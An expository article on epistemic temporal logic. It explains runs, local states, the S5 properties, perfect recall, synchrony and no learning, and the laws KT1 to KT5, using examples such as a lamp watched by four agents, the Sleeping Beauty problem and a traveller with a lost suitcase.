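# Perfect recall and synchrony in logics of knowledge and time

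## How the logic models an agent's knowledge over time

Logics of knowledge and time are formal languages for describing what an agent knows and how its knowledge changes over time. They combine epistemic logic, which has an operator for "the agent knows that", with temporal logic, which has operators such as "next" and "always". Computer scientists developed most of the theory to reason about networks of machines that exchange messages, but the agent can also be a person, a robot or a player in a card game.

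The question here is what guarantees that something an agent knows today will still be known tomorrow by that agent or whatever replaces it. In *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), Fagin, Halpern and Vardi remarked that most papers on knowledge over time tacitly assumed that knowledge accumulates. For example, a robot that learns a telephone number is assumed to still know it a few steps later. They called this an idealization. An agent that never forgets generally needs unbounded memory, because it must retain every message it has sent or received. A fixed amount of memory is enough only for limited interactions.

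The definition of knowledge in these logics does not supply the guarantee by itself. Seeing why takes a little machinery.

### Runs, points and local states

In a small example, two bits, x and y, get their values at time 0 and keep them from then on. An agent starts with no information about either bit and reads both at time 1. At time 2, the agent may keep all of its memory, lose part of it, or be replaced by another agent that starts from whatever the old one leaves behind.

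A *run* is one complete possible history of the system, giving the state of every agent and of the environment at each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a fixed rule determines what happens at time 2, the example has four equally likely runs, one for each combination of bit values. These are r00, r01, r10 and r11, with the value of x written first. A *point* is a run together with a time, written (r, m). For example, at (r10, 1) the agent has just read x = 1 and y = 0.

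At every point, each agent has a *local state*, which holds all the information the agent has there. The standard textbook on the subject, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), puts everything else that matters into the *environment*. In the example, the environment consists of the bits themselves. In a computer network, it might include messages in transit or whether a line is working. Whoever builds the model chooses the boundary, and can treat a message buffer as part of the environment or as another agent.

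A clock outside the system measures time, and the agents need not be able to see it. A tick doesn't have to be a second; in a model of poker, it could be one bet. If an agent knows the time, that information must be in its local state, like everything else it knows. The agent in the example has a clock for now, so its local state consists of the clock reading and the contents of its memory. This state is (0, blank) at time 0 in all four runs and (1, 10) at time 1 in run r10.

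It is often hard to decide what belongs in an agent's local state. For a poker player named Bob, it should surely include his cards and the bets so far, and perhaps what he has learned about Alice's bluffing. Fagin and colleagues ask whether it should also include his unhappy childhood, and they concede that describing a system well is "far more of an art than a science". All the knowledge that the logic ascribes to an agent depends on this choice.

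### When an agent knows something

Two points are *indistinguishable* to an agent if it has the same local state at both. The agent *knows* a statement p at a point if p is true at every point the agent cannot distinguish from that one. In symbols:

K p is true at (r, m) exactly when p is true at every point (r′, m′) where the agent has the same local state as at (r, m).

Two points that an agent cannot distinguish may differ in run, time, or both, so the agent may not know which history it is in or what time it is. The agent's *information set* at a point is the set of all points it cannot distinguish from that one. In a system with several agents, each has its own knowledge operator K.

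In the two-bit example, the agent's local state at time 0 is (0, blank) in every run, so its information set contains four points: (r00, 0), (r01, 0), (r10, 0) and (r11, 0). The statement x = 1 is true at two of them and false at the other two, so the agent does not know whether x is 1 or 0, and the same goes for y. Since the runs are equally likely, it should give probability 1/2 to x = 1 and 1/4 to each combination of the two bits. It does know that the time is 0, that the bits will never change, that it is about to read them, and that it does not know the value of x.

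At time 1 in run r10, the agent's local state is (1, 10). The agent has that state at no other point, so its information set has shrunk from four points to one. The agent now knows every statement true at (r10, 1), including that x = 1, that y = 0, and that the bits differ. The same happens in the other three runs, with different values for the bits.

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation (every point is indistinguishable from itself, the relation holds in both directions, and it carries over from one pair of points to the next). Four properties of K follow, which logicians know together as the S5 properties:

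- **Closure under consequence.** If the agent knows p, and knows that p implies q, then it knows q. If p and "p implies q" are both true throughout the information set, q must be true throughout it as well.
- **Truth.** If the agent knows p, then p is true. The point where the agent actually is always belongs to its information set. Philosophers have usually taken this property to be what separates knowledge from belief.
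- **Positive introspection.** If the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p.
- **Negative introspection.** If the agent does not know p, it knows that it does not know p.

Both introspection properties hold because the agent has the same local state at every point in the information set. It therefore has the same information set at each of these points, and so the same knowledge and the same gaps in it. The logic also has a rule of inference by which the agent knows any statement that is true at every point of the system. This is why the agent knows at time 0 that the bits never change.

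Philosophers have disputed these properties for decades, especially negative introspection. Fagin and colleagues leave the dispute open. They think that no single notion of knowledge is the right one, and that S5 suits many of the systems they want to analyse.

### Adding time

K by itself describes an agent's knowledge at one point. To express how that knowledge changes, the logic adds operators for what happens later in a run. Each example below is true at time 0 in run r10.

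- **Next p** is true at (r, m) if p is true at (r, m + 1). Example: next K(x = 1), because the agent reads the bits at time 1.
- **p until q** is true if q is true now or at some later time, and p is true at every time from now up to then. Example: not K(x = 1) until K(x = 1).
- **Eventually p** is true if p is true now or at some later time. Example: eventually K(y = 0).
- **Always p** is true if p is true now and at all later times. Example: always x = 1.

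"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other temporal operators. "Eventually p" means "true until p", where "true" stands for any statement that cannot be false, and "always p" means "it is not the case that eventually not p".

The order of K and the time operators matters, because "next K" describes what the agent will know one step later, while "K next" describes what the agent knows now about the next step. For example, next K(x = 1) is true at (r10, 0), since one step later the agent will know that x = 1. But K(next x = 1) is false there, because at time 0 the agent cannot rule out r00, where x will still be 0 one step later.

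The opening question can now be stated exactly. If K p is true at some point, is next K p, or even always K p, also true there? In run r10 at time 1, K(x = 1) is true. Whether next K(x = 1) is also true depends on the agent's local state at time 2, which the truth condition for K does not constrain. Fagin and colleagues say explicitly that the local state may lose information from one time to the next, and they consider the ability to model such losses a feature of their framework.

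In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi (2018) consider the class of all systems, with no restrictions on how local states develop. They prove that the S5 axioms for knowledge and the usual axioms for "next" and "until" suffice to derive every formula that is true at every point of every such system. No axiom connecting knowledge with time is needed. So without a further assumption about the agent, no general law guarantees that it will continue to know something it knows now, even a fixed fact such as x = 1.

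### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Knowledge in this sense is something an observer ascribes to an agent, and it depends only on the agent's local state and the set of runs. Suppose that at time 1 the agent writes down the bit x and whether it differs from the bit y, but not y itself. The agent still knows y, because only one value of y is compatible with its state. Or suppose an agent's memory contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes. The number is the same at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, and so are its factors. By the definition, the agent knows the factors, though it may have no practical way of finding them.

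Fagin and colleagues accept this. They do not assume that agents compute what they know or can answer questions based on it, and they are willing to ascribe knowledge even to a wire. In their 1986 paper, they contrast this approach with an older one in artificial intelligence, in which a machine's knowledge depended on what its data structures stored, such as formulas in a database. In the newer approach, it depends on the information that the machine's state carries, in whatever form.

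In one of the textbook's recurring examples, a sender has one bit to pass to a receiver over a line that sometimes loses messages. The sender keeps sending the bit until an acknowledgment arrives, and the receiver, once it has the bit, keeps sending acknowledgments. The receiver has three possible local states: nothing received yet, received 0, and received 1. In the state "received 0" it knows that the sender's bit is 0, because it reaches that state only in runs where the bit is 0. When an acknowledgment gets through, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver never knows that an acknowledgment has arrived, because its local state is the same whether the line delivered the acknowledgment or lost it.

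What an agent knows depends largely on which runs the analyst includes in the system. The line in the example can lose messages but cannot alter them. If it could also flip a bit, the receiver would not know what the sender had sent, even in the same local state.

This notion of knowledge is often too generous for predicting what an agent will say or do. Someone who has every clue needed to solve a puzzle may still fail to solve it, and Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it. But the notion is useful for studying whether knowledge lasts, because it separates losing information from failing to use it. An agent whose later state still determines the value of x has the information it needs in principle, whether or not it can use it, but if the state no longer determines x, no reasoning from that state can recover it.

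### Origins, and two assumptions about agents

Formal logic of knowledge goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it its first book-length treatment in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Philosophers of that period mostly studied a single agent and debated which axioms were right. Halpern and colleagues credit Sato with the first propositional logic of knowledge and time, in 1977. Lehmann followed in 1984, Parikh and Ramanujam in 1985, and Ladner and Reif in 1986. These logics looked alike but made different assumptions about the agents. *The complexity of reasoning about knowledge and time. I* (Halpern and Vardi, 1989) classified them by language and by four yes-or-no assumptions about the system: whether every run starts from the same state, whether agents know the time, whether they remember their past, and whether they ever learn. Sixteen combinations of assumptions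 and six languages gave 96 logics. The 1995 textbook then presented the model of runs and local states to a wider readership.

Two of those assumptions most affect whether an agent keeps its knowledge from one time to the next. *Perfect recall* means that an agent's present local state always determines the sequence of different local states it has been through. *Synchrony* means that an agent always knows the time.

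## What perfect recall and synchrony require

Suppose that at time 2 of the two-bit example, the agent remembers x but forgets y. Its local state is then (2, x = 1) at both (r10, 2) and (r11, 2). At time 1, its local states in these runs were different, (1, 10) and (1, 11). Perfect recall rules out this forgetting because the agent can no longer tell which of those two states it was in.

### Perfect recall

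An agent's *local-state sequence* at (r, m) is the list of local states it has had in run r from time 0 up to and including time m, with consecutive repetitions left out. If its states have been s, s, t, s, s, its local-state sequence is s, t, s. The agent has perfect recall if the following always holds:

If the agent cannot distinguish (r, m) from (r′, m′), then it has the same local-state sequence at both.

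The definition removes consecutive repetitions because otherwise any agent with perfect recall would know the time. If every step counted, the sequence at time m would have m + 1 entries, so two points could have equal sequences only if they had the same time. But someone who sits in a dark room and loses track of the hours need not have forgotten anything. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* explains that an agent that doesn't notice time passing cannot tell three rounds in the same state from one. In *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators in S5 and sub-S5*, Witzel (2010) likewise wants a notion of perfect recall that neither assumes nor implies a sense of time.

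Perfect recall concerns only the agent's own past states, so an agent that takes in little has little to remember. For example, a stone modelled as an agent with the same local state at every point has perfect recall.

Halpern and colleagues list several equivalent conditions. The most useful one replaces whole sequences with single points:

If the agent cannot distinguish (r, m) from (r′, m′), then for every time k ≤ m there is a time k′ ≤ m′ such that it cannot distinguish (r, k) from (r′, k′).

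In other words, every earlier point in one run has an indistinguishable counterpart earlier in the other. So if the agent considers a run possible now, it has considered that run possible all along. The agent that lost y doesn't meet this condition, because (r10, 1) has no counterpart in r11.

If the sequences are equal, then counterparts exist. The agent's state at (r, k) appears in the sequence at (r, m), so it also appears in the sequence at (r′, m′), which means the agent was in that state at some time k′ ≤ m′.

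We prove the converse by induction on m + m′. When m = m′ = 0, each sequence contains only the shared present state. Now let m > 0. By the condition, (r, m − 1) has a counterpart (r′, k′). If k′ = m′, the agent's state did not change between m − 1 and m, so the step added nothing to its sequence, and the induction hypothesis gives the result. The same reasoning applies with the runs swapped. Otherwise, (r, m − 1) has a counterpart before m′, and (r′, m′ − 1) has one before m. Then the sequence at (r, m − 1) is an initial part of the sequence at (r′, m′ − 1), and vice versa, so the two are equal. Adding the shared present state to both keeps them equal.

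### Synchrony, no learning and the unique initial state

A system is *synchronous* if points that an agent cannot distinguish always have the same time. The agent doesn't need a separate clock if its local state determines the time. In an example of Halpern's, Alice tosses two coins and sees both results, while Bob learns the first result only after the second toss. Alice's state is the list of results so far, and its length gives the time. If Bob's state were empty both before and after the first toss, he could not tell time 0 from time 1, so Halpern adds a "tick" to it at time 1.

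An older and slightly weaker definition, which Halpern and colleagues mention, requires only that an agent never be in the same state at two different times in one run. With perfect recall the two definitions are equivalent, but without it they can differ. Suppose an agent's states are a, b, c, … in one run and b, a, c, … in another, and no state repeats within a run. This satisfies the weaker definition, but when the agent is in state a, it doesn't know whether the time is 0 or 1.

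*No learning* places a condition on an agent's future like the one perfect recall places on its past. If an agent cannot distinguish two points, it must go through the same sequence of local states from both points onward, again ignoring consecutive repetitions. The agent in the two-bit example does learn, since it starts in the same state in all four runs and is in a different state in each by time 1. Halpern and colleagues trace the notion to Ladner and Reif, who had blindfold games in mind. A blindfolded player who follows a fixed series of moves may be unsure how far the game has got, but sees nothing that would distinguish one run from another.

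A counterpart for every earlier point is enough for perfect recall, but for no learning, requiring a counterpart for every later point is weaker than requiring equal future sequences. Suppose an agent's states are a, b, c, b, c, … in one run and a, c, b, c, b, … in another. The agent never rules out either run, because b and c keep recurring in both, but its future sequences from time 0 differ. The induction for perfect recall worked back to time 0, and a run has no last time to serve as the base case for a similar induction. Halpern and colleagues chose the stronger definition because it better fits the blindfolded player. The two definitions are equivalent in a synchronous system or for an agent with perfect recall.

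A system has a *unique initial state* if every run starts from the same state of all the agents and the environment. The two-bit example does not have one, because the values of the bits in the environment already differ between runs at time 0. It would have one if the bits got their values at time 1.

These conditions can interact. In a synchronous system with a unique initial state, an agent that never learns also has perfect recall. At time 0 the agent cannot tell any two runs apart. Since it never learns and always knows the time, it cannot tell them apart at any later time either. All it ever knows about its situation is the time and whatever is true in every run at that time, so it has nothing to forget.

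### Four agents watching a lamp

Perfect recall and synchrony do not imply each other. To see this, take a lamp that is on or off at each time, with one run for every possible pattern, and four agents that watch it and differ only in what they store:

| Agent | Local state after off, off, on | Perfect recall | Synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log with a clock | off, off, on | yes | yes |
| Log of changes only | off, on | yes | no |
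| Clock and latest observation | time 2, on | no | yes |
| Latest observation only | on | no | no |

The full log contains every earlier version of itself, and its length gives the time.

The log of changes also contains all its earlier versions. If it now reads "off, on", its only earlier version was "off". But it reads "off" at time 0 and still reads "off" at time 1 if the lamp has not changed, so the log does not determine the time.

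The agent with a clock and the latest observation always knows the time, but it lacks perfect recall. At time 1, its state is the same whether the lamp went from off to on or was on from the start, even though its states at time 0 were different in the two cases.

The agent that remembers only its latest observation cannot tell "on" at time 0 from "on" after a period of "off", so it has neither perfect recall nor synchrony.

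### Three consequences

An agent with perfect recall never returns to a local state it has left. If it left state s and later returned, its local state would be the same both times but its local-state sequence would be longer the second time, which contradicts the definition. The agent that goes through states s, t, s in the example above therefore lacks perfect recall. Resetting an agent to an earlier state, such as by restoring a saved model, also breaks perfect recall.

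**An agent with perfect recall generally needs unboundedly many local states.** Such an agent never returns to a state it has left, so with only N states it can change state at most N − 1 times in a run. An agent without a clock that reads two bits and keeps them needs only five states, one for its blank memory and one for each possible reading. For an agent that keeps observing, no fixed number is enough, and how fast the number grows depends on what the agent stores. At time 9, the full log of the lamp can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The log of changes has had only 20 possible states by then, because its first entry and length determine the rest.

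Synchrony also requires infinitely many states, with or without perfect recall, because runs never end and the same state cannot occur at two different times. A machine with finite memory can satisfy synchrony only for a limited period, because its clock must eventually repeat a reading.

**With synchrony added, the set of runs an agent considers possible can only shrink.** More precisely, if the agent cannot distinguish (r, m + 1) from (r′, m + 1), then it could not distinguish (r, m) from (r′, m) either. Halpern gives a short proof:

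1. By synchrony, the agent is in a different local state at each time of a run. Its local-state sequence at time m + 1 therefore has no repetitions to leave out, and has exactly m + 2 entries.
2. By perfect recall, the agent has the same sequence at (r, m + 1) and (r′, m + 1).
3. Removing the last entry from both leaves the agent's sequences at (r, m) and (r′, m), which must be equal too. Their last entries are the agent's local states at those two points, so it could not distinguish them.

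A run that is possible for the agent at time m + 1 was therefore already possible for it at time m. In the two-bit example with full memory, the number of possible runs falls from four to one at time 1 and stays at one. Without perfect recall, a run that the agent has ruled out can become possible again. For example, the lamp watcher with a clock and only the latest observation rules out all runs in which the lamp starts on when it sees "off" at time 0. If it sees "on" at time 1, some of those runs become possible for it again.

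The counterpart condition shows that perfect recall alone ensures that an agent never again considers possible a run it has ruled out. If the system is also synchronous, the agent's information sets at each time divide the runs into separate groups, and each later division splits the earlier groups further or leaves them as they are. Probabilists call such a sequence of divisions a *filtration*. The log of changes does not produce one. If the log still reads "off" at time 1, the agent considers possible every run in which the lamp starts off. If it reads "off, on" at time 1, the agent considers possible only the runs in which the lamp starts off and later comes on. The second group lies inside the first, so the groups at time 1 are not separate.

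Even an agent with perfect recall and synchrony loses some knowledge. Witzel points out that when the agent learns p, it stops knowing that it does not know p.

### Definitions in game theory and belief logic

Game theorists use the term perfect recall for a stronger condition. Harold Kuhn introduced it in 1953 and explained that, under it, the rules let each player remember everything he knew at his earlier moves and every choice he made there. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives a current version. Each history of play has a list of the information sets the player has met and the actions the player has chosen, and the player has perfect recall if all histories in the same information set have the same list.

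The game theorists' definition of perfect recall requires a player to remember her own actions, while the definition in the logic of knowledge and time does not. Suppose a player presses a left or a right button, gets no feedback, and then has to press again. If her local states are "first press" and "second press", she has perfect recall in the logic of knowledge and time, because her sequence of local states at the second press is always the same. By the game theorists' definition she does not, because she no longer knows which button she pressed. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) uses the term A-loss recall for this kind of forgetting and distinguishes it from losing a signal that the player once received. The definitions no longer disagree if the modeller includes each action in the local state that follows it.

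*Memory and perfect recall in extensive games* (Bonanno, 2004) splits the game-theoretic notion of perfect recall into two independent parts, memory of past knowledge and memory of past actions. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger) reports a third part, that past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for the player. It also proves that Kuhn's definition and two later ones are equivalent, even for games that never end.

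Game theory also has a counterpart of synchrony. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) treats it as a separate assumption called timeability, which means that whenever players move, they know how many actions have come before. But memory and time are harder to separate in games than in the lamp example. In *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory*, Bonanno (2004) proves that a player can remember past knowledge at every point of a game, including points where someone else moves, only if all the decision points in any one information set come after the same number of steps.

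The two fields also differ on how normal perfect recall is. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger think the assumption seems mandatory because a game without it does not properly capture rational behaviour. Halpern calls imperfect recall the norm, because people and computers have limited resources and forget.

Perfect recall is ambiguous in another way when agents can be wrong. Witzel compares two conditions in epistemic temporal logic, which describes histories as sequences of events. The first requires an agent to have gone through the same sequence of information sets in every history it considers possible. The second requires every history the agent considers possible after an event to continue one it considered possible before. The two conditions are equivalent for knowledge with the S5 properties.

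Suppose someone tells an agent that a coin landed heads, regardless of how it landed, and the agent believes it. Later the agent becomes unsure. Its experience is the same in the heads history and the tails history, so it satisfies the condition on experience. But it had ruled out tails and now considers tails possible again, so it fails the condition on histories. Witzel concludes that the right definition for such agents depends on the situation. An agent that satisfies the condition on experience must have both introspection properties, and if its beliefs are also always true, it has all the S5 properties.

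### Which moments the model includes

Even under a fixed definition of perfect recall, whether an agent has it can depend on which moments the modeller includes. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, a drug makes her forget it. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

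Halpern's simplest model has one run for each result and leaves out the time when Beauty is asleep. She has three local states, b before the experiment, w when awake during it, and a afterwards:

- Heads: b, w, a
- Tails: b, w, w, a

Beauty has perfect recall in this model, despite the drug. With repetitions left out, her sequence of states is always b, w when she is awake during the experiment, and b, w, a when it is over. She never has a state that records the first waking, so the drug has nothing to erase. The system is not synchronous, because in state w she doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Her information set grows from two points before the experiment to three on waking, although there are still only two possible runs. The same model fits a story without a drug, in which Beauty does not notice time passing.

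If the model includes her sleep as a state s, the run for tails becomes b, s, w, s, w, a. Beauty now returns to states she has left, so she lacks perfect recall.

Halpern's second model again leaves out Beauty's sleep but adds two runs in which she finds out on Monday what day it is. In the added run for tails, her states are b, M, w, where M means she is awake and knows that it is Monday. On Tuesday she is in state w, which she reaches in the original runs by the sequence b, w. She has forgotten being in M, so she lacks perfect recall in this model too.

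Halpern remarks that in the simplest model Beauty also has perfect recall by the game theorists' definition. This is true only if she has no choices to make. If she had to answer a question each time she woke, the run in which the coin lands tails would pass through the same information set twice. Game theorists call this *absent-mindedness*, and their definition of perfect recall excludes it. In the logic of knowledge and time she would still have perfect recall, provided that her local state kept no record of her answers.

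## Which knowledge is guaranteed to last, and under which assumption

Once an agent with perfect recall has ruled out a run, it never considers that run possible again. This implies laws of the form "if the agent knows this now, it will know that later". Halpern and colleagues study five laws linking knowledge with time, which they call KT1 to KT5. Each law is true at every point of every system that satisfies the assumption in the last column.

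| Law | In symbols | In words | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT1 | K always p → always K p | If the agent knows that p will always be true, it will always know p. | Perfect recall |
| KT2 | K next p → next K p | If the agent knows that p will be true one step later, then one step later it will know p. | Perfect recall and synchrony |
| KT3 | K p and next (K q and not K s) → not K not (K p until (K q until not s)) | See below. | Perfect recall |
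| KT4 | (K p until K q) → K (K p until K q) | If the agent will know p until it knows q, it already knows that this will happen. | No learning |
| KT5 | next K p → K next p | If the agent will know p one step later, it already knows that p will be true then. | No learning and synchrony |

KT1 and KT2 swap the order of K and a time operator, so the agent will know in the future what it now knows about the future.

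### Why KT1 and KT2 hold

To prove KT1, suppose that K always p is true at (r, m), and take any time n ≥ m. Let (r′, n′) be any point that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, n).

1. By perfect recall, the earlier point (r, m) has a counterpart in r′. That is, there is a time k′ ≤ n′ such that the agent cannot distinguish (r, m) from (r′, k′).
2. At (r, m) the agent knows that p will always be true, so "always p" is true at (r′, k′).
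3. Since n′ is not earlier than k′, p is true at (r′, n′).

So p is true throughout the agent's information set at (r, n), which means that the agent knows p there.

The proof does not depend on the number of steps between k′ and n′, but that number matters for KT2 because "next p" refers to exactly one step. Suppose that K next p is true at (r, m), and let (r′, n′) be any point that the agent cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1). By synchrony, n′ = m + 1. With perfect recall and synchrony, the set of runs an agent considers possible can only shrink, so the agent could not distinguish (r, m) from (r′, m) either. Therefore "next p" is true at (r′, m), and p is true at (r′, m + 1).

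In a synchronous system, KT1 follows from KT2. If the agent knows that p will always be true, it knows that "always p" will still be true one step later. By KT2, it will then know "always p" at that step, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

### Knowledge of stable statements

A statement is *stable* if, once true, it stays true for the rest of the run. "The lamp has been on at least once" is stable, and "the lamp is on" is not. Run-based statements such as x = 1 are stable because their truth value never changes within a run. The main guarantee about lasting knowledge concerns these statements:

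If an agent has perfect recall and knows a stable statement p, it will always know p.

Because p is stable, "p implies always p" is true at every point of the system, so the agent knows this implication. The agent also knows p, so by closure under consequence it knows "always p". By KT1, it will always know p. The proof does not assume synchrony, so the guarantee also holds for an agent that has lost track of time.

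The statement p must be stable in every run the agent considers possible, not just in the actual one. Suppose the bit x could flip in some of those runs. Then an agent that read x = 1 might no longer know that x = 1 a step later, even if it remembers the reading and x never flips in the actual run. The agent only needs to know that p, if true now, will stay true, so p can be unstable in runs the agent has ruled out.

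A puzzle in *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) shows why the guarantee is useful. A small version has six numbered coins. One of coins 1 to 5 is false, either lighter or heavier than the others, and coin 6 is known to be genuine. The agent has two weighings to find the false coin. It first weighs coins 1 and 2 against coins 5 and 6, and coins 1 and 2 are lighter. So coin 1 or coin 2 is light, or coin 5 is heavy. The agent then weighs coin 1 against coin 2, and coin 1 is lighter.

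The second weighing alone shows only that coin 1 is light or coin 2 is heavy. The first weighing has already ruled out that coin 2 is heavy, so coin 1 is false. Which coin is false, and whether it is light or heavy, never changes during the puzzle, so an agent with perfect recall keeps everything it learns about this and can combine the results. An agent that remembered only its latest weighing could not solve the puzzle this way.

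The guarantee extends to what agents know about each other. If Alice has perfect recall and p is stable, then "Alice knows p" is also stable. If Bob has perfect recall too and knows that Alice knows p, he will always know it. The same argument works for any number of levels. But if Alice lacks perfect recall, "Alice knows p" need not be stable, and Bob may lose his knowledge of it even if he has perfect recall.

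If a statement can be any condition on points, whether or not the formal language can express it, then an agent has perfect recall exactly when it never loses knowledge of a stable statement. To see why no weaker assumption is enough, suppose an agent lacks perfect recall. Then there are indistinguishable points (r, n) and (r′, n′), and a time m ≤ n, such that the agent can distinguish (r, m) from every point of r′ up to time n′. Let s be the agent's local state at (r, m). The statement "the agent has been in state s" is stable, and the agent knows it at (r, m), because it is in state s at every point it cannot distinguish from that one. At (r, n) the agent no longer knows the statement, because it considers (r′, n′) possible, where it has never been in state s.

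### Statements the guarantee does not cover

An agent with a clock knows at noon that it is noon, but a minute later it is no longer noon. An agent can know only what is true (the truth property), so no assumption about memory could preserve this knowledge.

Perfect recall does preserve knowledge of related stable statements. At noon the agent knows that noon has come, and it will know this from then on. More generally, if an agent with perfect recall knows p, it will always know afterwards that p was true at some time. If the system is also synchronous, then by KT2 an agent that knows p will be true at the next step will know p at that step. For example, if each step lasts a minute, the agent knows at noon that it will be 12:01 one step later, so one step later it knows that it is 12:01. An agent with perfect recall but no clock may then know only that it is noon or later.

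Statements about the agent's own ignorance are another exception. The classic example is the Moore sentence, "p is true but you do not know p". If someone truthfully tells an agent, "x is 1, but you don't know it", the agent then knows that x is 1, which makes the sentence false.

The agent never knew the whole sentence "p, and I do not know p", so it has no knowledge here to lose. To know the sentence, it would have to know p and also know that it does not know p. By the truth property, the second implies that it does not know p, which contradicts the first. The agent does learn that x was 1 and that it did not know this, and with perfect recall it keeps both. Bob can know that x is 1 and that Alice does not know it, but this statement is not stable, and he stops knowing it when Alice finds out.

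Logicians call a formula *successful* if, whenever it is true, it stays true after one deletes every point where it was false. Deleting these points models learning the formula. The Moore sentence is unsuccessful, since it never stays true after such a deletion. In *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, Holliday and Icard describe characterizing the successful formulas by their form alone as a well-known open problem. They show that in any single-agent logic of knowledge or belief whose laws all hold in S5, every unsuccessful formula is unsuccessful because of Moore-like phenomena.

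### Why perfect recall needs a stronger law than KT1

KT1 was enough to prove the guarantee for stable statements, but it reportedly does not capture everything the logic can express about perfect recall. An early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that the S5 axioms, the usual axioms for "next" and "until", and KT1 suffice to derive every formula that is true at every point of every system with perfect recall. Halpern and colleagues report that van der Meyden (1994) disproved this conjecture in *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall*.

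A small system shows what goes wrong. A traveller leaves home for a hotel, either by road or by air, and in one run the airline loses her suitcase:

- Run 1: home, hotel, hotel, … (the suitcase is never missing)
- Run 2: home, airport, hotel, hotel, … (the suitcase is never missing)
- Run 3: home, airport, hotel, hotel, … (the suitcase is missing from her arrival at the hotel onwards)

Her local state is just her current location. She lacks perfect recall, because at the hotel she cannot tell whether she came through the airport. She also does not know whether the suitcase is missing.

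Even so, every instance of KT1 that the language can express is true here. At home, she considers all three runs possible from their start, so anything she knows will always be true is true at every point of the system. At the hotel, her information set never changes again. KT1 could therefore fail only at the airport, where she has ruled out run 1 but will consider it possible again when she reaches the hotel. From the hotel onwards, though, run 1 is exactly like run 2: she is in the same place with the same information, and the suitcase is not missing. Formulas built from these facts with K, "next" and "until" concern only the present, the future and what the agent knows, so each has the same truth value at the hotel in both runs. Anything she knew at the airport would always be true is therefore also true at the hotel in run 1.

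KT3 is false here, which shows what it adds. Under KT3, if the agent knows p now, and one step later will know q but not know s, then it now considers possible a course of events in which it knows p until it knows q, and from then on knows q until s is false.

Let p be "she is at home", q "she is at the hotel", and s "the suitcase is not missing". At home in run 1, the traveller knows p. One step later she knows q but does not know s, because she cannot rule out run 3. So by KT3, while still at home, she would have to consider possible a run in which she goes straight from home to the hotel and finds the suitcase missing there. No such run exists, because the suitcase goes missing only on the way through the airport.

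All the S5 and temporal axioms and every instance of KT1 are true throughout this system, and the rules of inference derive only formulas that are true throughout a system from formulas that are true throughout it. KT3 therefore cannot be derived from these axioms and KT1.

KT3 holds for an agent with perfect recall because the agent remembers the sequence of local states it has been through. Suppose that one step later the agent considers a point possible where s is false. On the way to that point, it went through the same sequence of local states as in the actual run, so it passed directly from its present state to its next one. It knows p in its present state and q in its next state, which gives the course of events that KT3 requires. If its state does not change in the step, it already considers the point where s is false possible now, so KT3 holds.

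KT1 follows from KT3. Replacing p and q in KT3 with statements that cannot be false gives a simpler law: if the agent knows that s will always be true, then one step later it will know s. Let s be "always p", where p is now any statement. An agent that knows "always p" still knows it one step later, and so at every later time. It therefore also knows p at each of these times.

At the airport the traveller knows that she has been to the airport, but at the hotel she no longer knows this. The statement is stable, so her case is consistent with the equivalence between having perfect recall and keeping knowledge of stable statements. The only problem is that the example's language has no formula for the statement, because its operators cannot refer to the past and none of its basic statements records where she has been.

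### The laws for no learning

KT4 and KT5 are about an agent that never rules out anything new. The agent in the two-bit example does learn, and KT5 fails for it at time 0 in run r10, where next K(x = 1) is true but K(next x = 1) is false.

The proof of KT5 is as short as that of KT2. Suppose the agent will know p at (r, m + 1), and take any point it cannot distinguish from (r, m). By synchrony, this point is (r′, m) for some run r′. Since the agent never learns, it cannot distinguish (r, m + 1) from (r′, m + 1). So p is true at (r′, m + 1), and the agent already knows at (r, m) that p will be true one step later.

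KT4 serves the same purpose when there is no clock. A blindfolded player who follows a fixed series of moves might know p for as long as she is in one local state, and then know q in the next. She will go through the same sequence of local states from every point she cannot distinguish from the present one, though perhaps at a different pace. "K p until K q" is therefore true at all these points, so she knows it.

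When an agent has perfect recall and synchrony and never learns, KT2 and KT5 both hold, so "K next p" and "next K p" are equivalent. Before each step, the agent can work out everything it will know after that step.

### Which laws are enough

Halpern and colleagues prove that KT1 to KT5 are enough to fill in what the S5 and temporal axioms leave out. An axiom system is *complete* for a class of systems if one can derive from it every formula that is true at every point of every system in the class. The table gives the laws that make the basic axioms complete, for any number of agents but without common knowledge:

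| Assumptions about the system | Laws to add |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Synchrony, a unique initial state, or both | None |
| Perfect recall | KT3 |
| Perfect recall and synchrony | KT2 |
| No learning | KT4 |
| No learning and synchrony | KT5 |
| Perfect recall and no learning | KT3 and KT4 |
| Perfect recall, no learning and synchrony | KT2 and KT5 |
| No learning, synchrony and a unique initial state | KT2, KT5, and "any two agents know the same things" |

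Adding a unique initial state to perfect recall, with or without synchrony, requires no further laws.

Synchrony is a strong assumption, but by itself it adds no law. To prove this, Halpern and colleagues construct synchronous systems in which any course of events that can begin at one time can also begin at any other. The agents always know the time, but they cannot infer anything from it about what is happening. Any formula that the basic axioms do not refute can be true in such a system. Synchrony matters only when combined with an assumption that links an agent's knowledge at different times. Perfect recall is such an assumption, which is why adding synchrony to it allows KT2 to replace the more complicated KT3.

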